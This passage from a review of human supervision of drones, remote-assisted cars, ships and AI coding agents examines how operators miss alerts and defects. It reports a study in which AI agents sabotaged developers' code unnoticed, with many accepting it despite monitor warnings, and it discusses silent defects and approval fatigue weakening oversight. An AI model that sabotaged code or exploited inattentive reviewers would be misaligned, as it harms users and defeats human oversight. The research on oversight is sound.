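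Unlike the camera views, the vest also pointed to each hazard. A comparison with on-screen arrows would have shown whether the benefit came from touch or from the pointing. Because the sound marked the start of each hazard for everyone, the experiment did not test whether vibration would get the attention of an operator absorbed in something else. The difference between the car and the drone is still a reason not to assume that a display tested on one will work equally well for the other, though the drone trials also had more hazard positions and a more complicated vibration code.

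### People who supervise several AI agents

Some software developers now run several AI coding agents at once and describe lapses that sound like fixation. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at their own research organisation, most of whom ran two to four agents at a time. Ten arranged their screens to see every agent at a glance. One relied on such glances but occasionally missed alerts when absorbed in one agent's work. The developers were most likely to miss agents' questions and errors, so an agent might sit idle until someone happened to come back to it.

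Developers cannot solve the problem by reading everything the agents write. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent produces 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. With three agents writing at once, a developer who did nothing but read could read only 4 or 5 percent of their output.

Long and colleagues therefore built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, logs each agent's work and shows all the agents on one dashboard. Each task has a card that is blue while the agent is working, turns green when the agent reports that it has finished, and blinks yellow when the agent needs the developer. Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on six small coding jobs with the tool, and up to 20 minutes on six others without it.

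| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me", out of 7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents, out of 7 | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Success in redirecting an agent, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.13 (not significant) |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.94 | 4.31 (not significant) |

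The gain in finished jobs is good evidence that the tool as a whole helped, because the researchers checked the recordings and the code. The evidence that people missed fewer requests is weaker, because it comes from the developers' own ratings, and they knew the tool was being tested. Long and colleagues did not track gaze, and they tested the planning, the log and the dashboard only together.

Developers also did not have to review the agents' code, which matters because the quickest way to supervise more agents is to check each one less carefully. In the fan-out formula, halving the interaction time nearly doubles the number of agents one person can handle, even if the person saves that time by reviewing carelessly. One participant reported tending to keep moving forward and inspect less deeply when using the tool.

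Inspecting the work may be the harder part. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes did the work correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect, an error that nothing on the screen revealed. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw that evidence and misinterpreted it. This last mistake resembles De Keyser and Woods's "everything is O.K." pattern, in which people explain away a sign of trouble.

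Explicit warnings do not always help. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent did not notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. When a monitor warned them about it, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the alerts.

The closest result to attentional tunneling comes from people supervising a single agent as it used websites. Some pages contained dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that participants focused on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of the rest of the page, which several of them noticed themselves. Even so, supervision made people less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks.

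No study seems to have measured how often people stay too long with one AI agent while another needs them. Research on how people oversee AI systems in real work is only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), and most existing experiments use artificial checking tasks. The interviews and ratings make fixation plausible, but they cannot show how common it is or how much harm it does.

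### Four differences between the settings

The drone column below describes the task with moving hazards in which Gartenberg and colleagues tested their overload model.

| | Simulated drones | Driverless cars with remote help | Supervised ships | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can software compute the future path? | Yes, the drones fly straight | Yes, but other traffic may change it | Yes, until another vessel turns | No, only a planned order of tasks |
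| How long can a task wait? | About 40 seconds | Often minutes, once the car has stopped safely | A few minutes before a collision | Often hours, at the cost of idle time |
| Can it pause and ask? | No | Yes, if it recognises the problem | It can slow down, but needs room to stop | Yes, if it recognises the problem |
| Is an error visible on screen? | Yes, the path crosses a hazard | Sometimes, in the camera view | Usually on the map, less reliably on video | Often not |

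Waiting is usually safe for a coding agent, but one that is about to delete a database can do serious harm within seconds. The safe waiting time therefore depends on what the agent is about to do.

An agent's ability to pause and ask also has a drawback. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that people allow it more autonomy as they gain experience. An agent's questions are therefore useful cues only while they are rare enough for people to read them. Motional's vehicles can likewise send a human supervisor a proposed plan to approve, and someone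 who has approved hundreds of good plans may look less closely at the next one.

### Which predictions would transfer?

Projected paths should transfer best to ships, because the forecast is mostly geometry. If r is another vessel's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity, and both hold their course and speed, they will be closest after

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

Suppose a small boat is 300 metres west and 800 metres north of the ship, and is moving relative to it at 2 metres per second east and 6 south. Then r · v is −5,400 and |v|² is 40, so the two will be closest in 135 seconds, at about 32 metres apart. A display could show this while the operator still had time to act. The same calculation for the ship and the dock would have given a warning even while the navigators were looking elsewhere. The calculation fails when a vessel changes course, as the small boat in the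 Oslo fjord scenario eventually did.

Predicting a collision would seldom help a driverless car's remote assistant, because the car has to brake or swerve before a person could respond. Waymo states that its cars' requests for remote help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. A what-if display is more promising. If the car proposes a route around an obstacle, the display could show where the car would end up and which lane it would block, so the assistant could judge the plan more quickly.

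Workload forecasts also apply to fleets, but they are more useful to the people who plan shifts than to individual remote assistants. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day so that it has enough staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more, move work to another centre or put fewer cars on the road. These forecasts need frequent updating. At Motional, unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent, so a forecast based on the 2022 requests would prepare staff for the wrong work.

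The simplest useful forecast for a coding agent is how long its task normally takes. Developers told Long and colleagues that they checked on a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes if it was still running after ten. Software could flag such a delay without understanding the code, but it would miss an agent that finished on time with a hidden defect. Long and colleagues' dashboard shows which tasks are done, running or next, but they did not test a forecast of when an agent would finish or need help.

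Software could also predict that a developer is about to leave an agent's question unanswered. It might not need an eye tracker, because it can record whether she has opened the agent's window since the question appeared. But the overload model based its warnings on the time left before a drone reached a hazard, and an idle coding agent usually has no such deadline. A reminder at the next stopping point in her work would probably be as effective as a precisely timed one, and interrupt her less.

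Predicting that an agent will make a mistake is much harder, because it requires a model of the agent. If an agent has left a silent defect in 1 of 20 similar tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent, which is too wide for a developer to judge whether the next task needs a careful review. The formula for two ships stays the same, but a new version of the agent may make different mistakes.

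Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by forecasting the harm a mistake would do instead of the chance that the agent will make one. Software can often determine from the files an agent has changed whether a mistake would affect the wording of a button or every customer's records. Suppose agent 3 is still working on the button and agent 5 has just finished changing the customer database. The dashboard could put agent 5's work first and open it at the changed lines.
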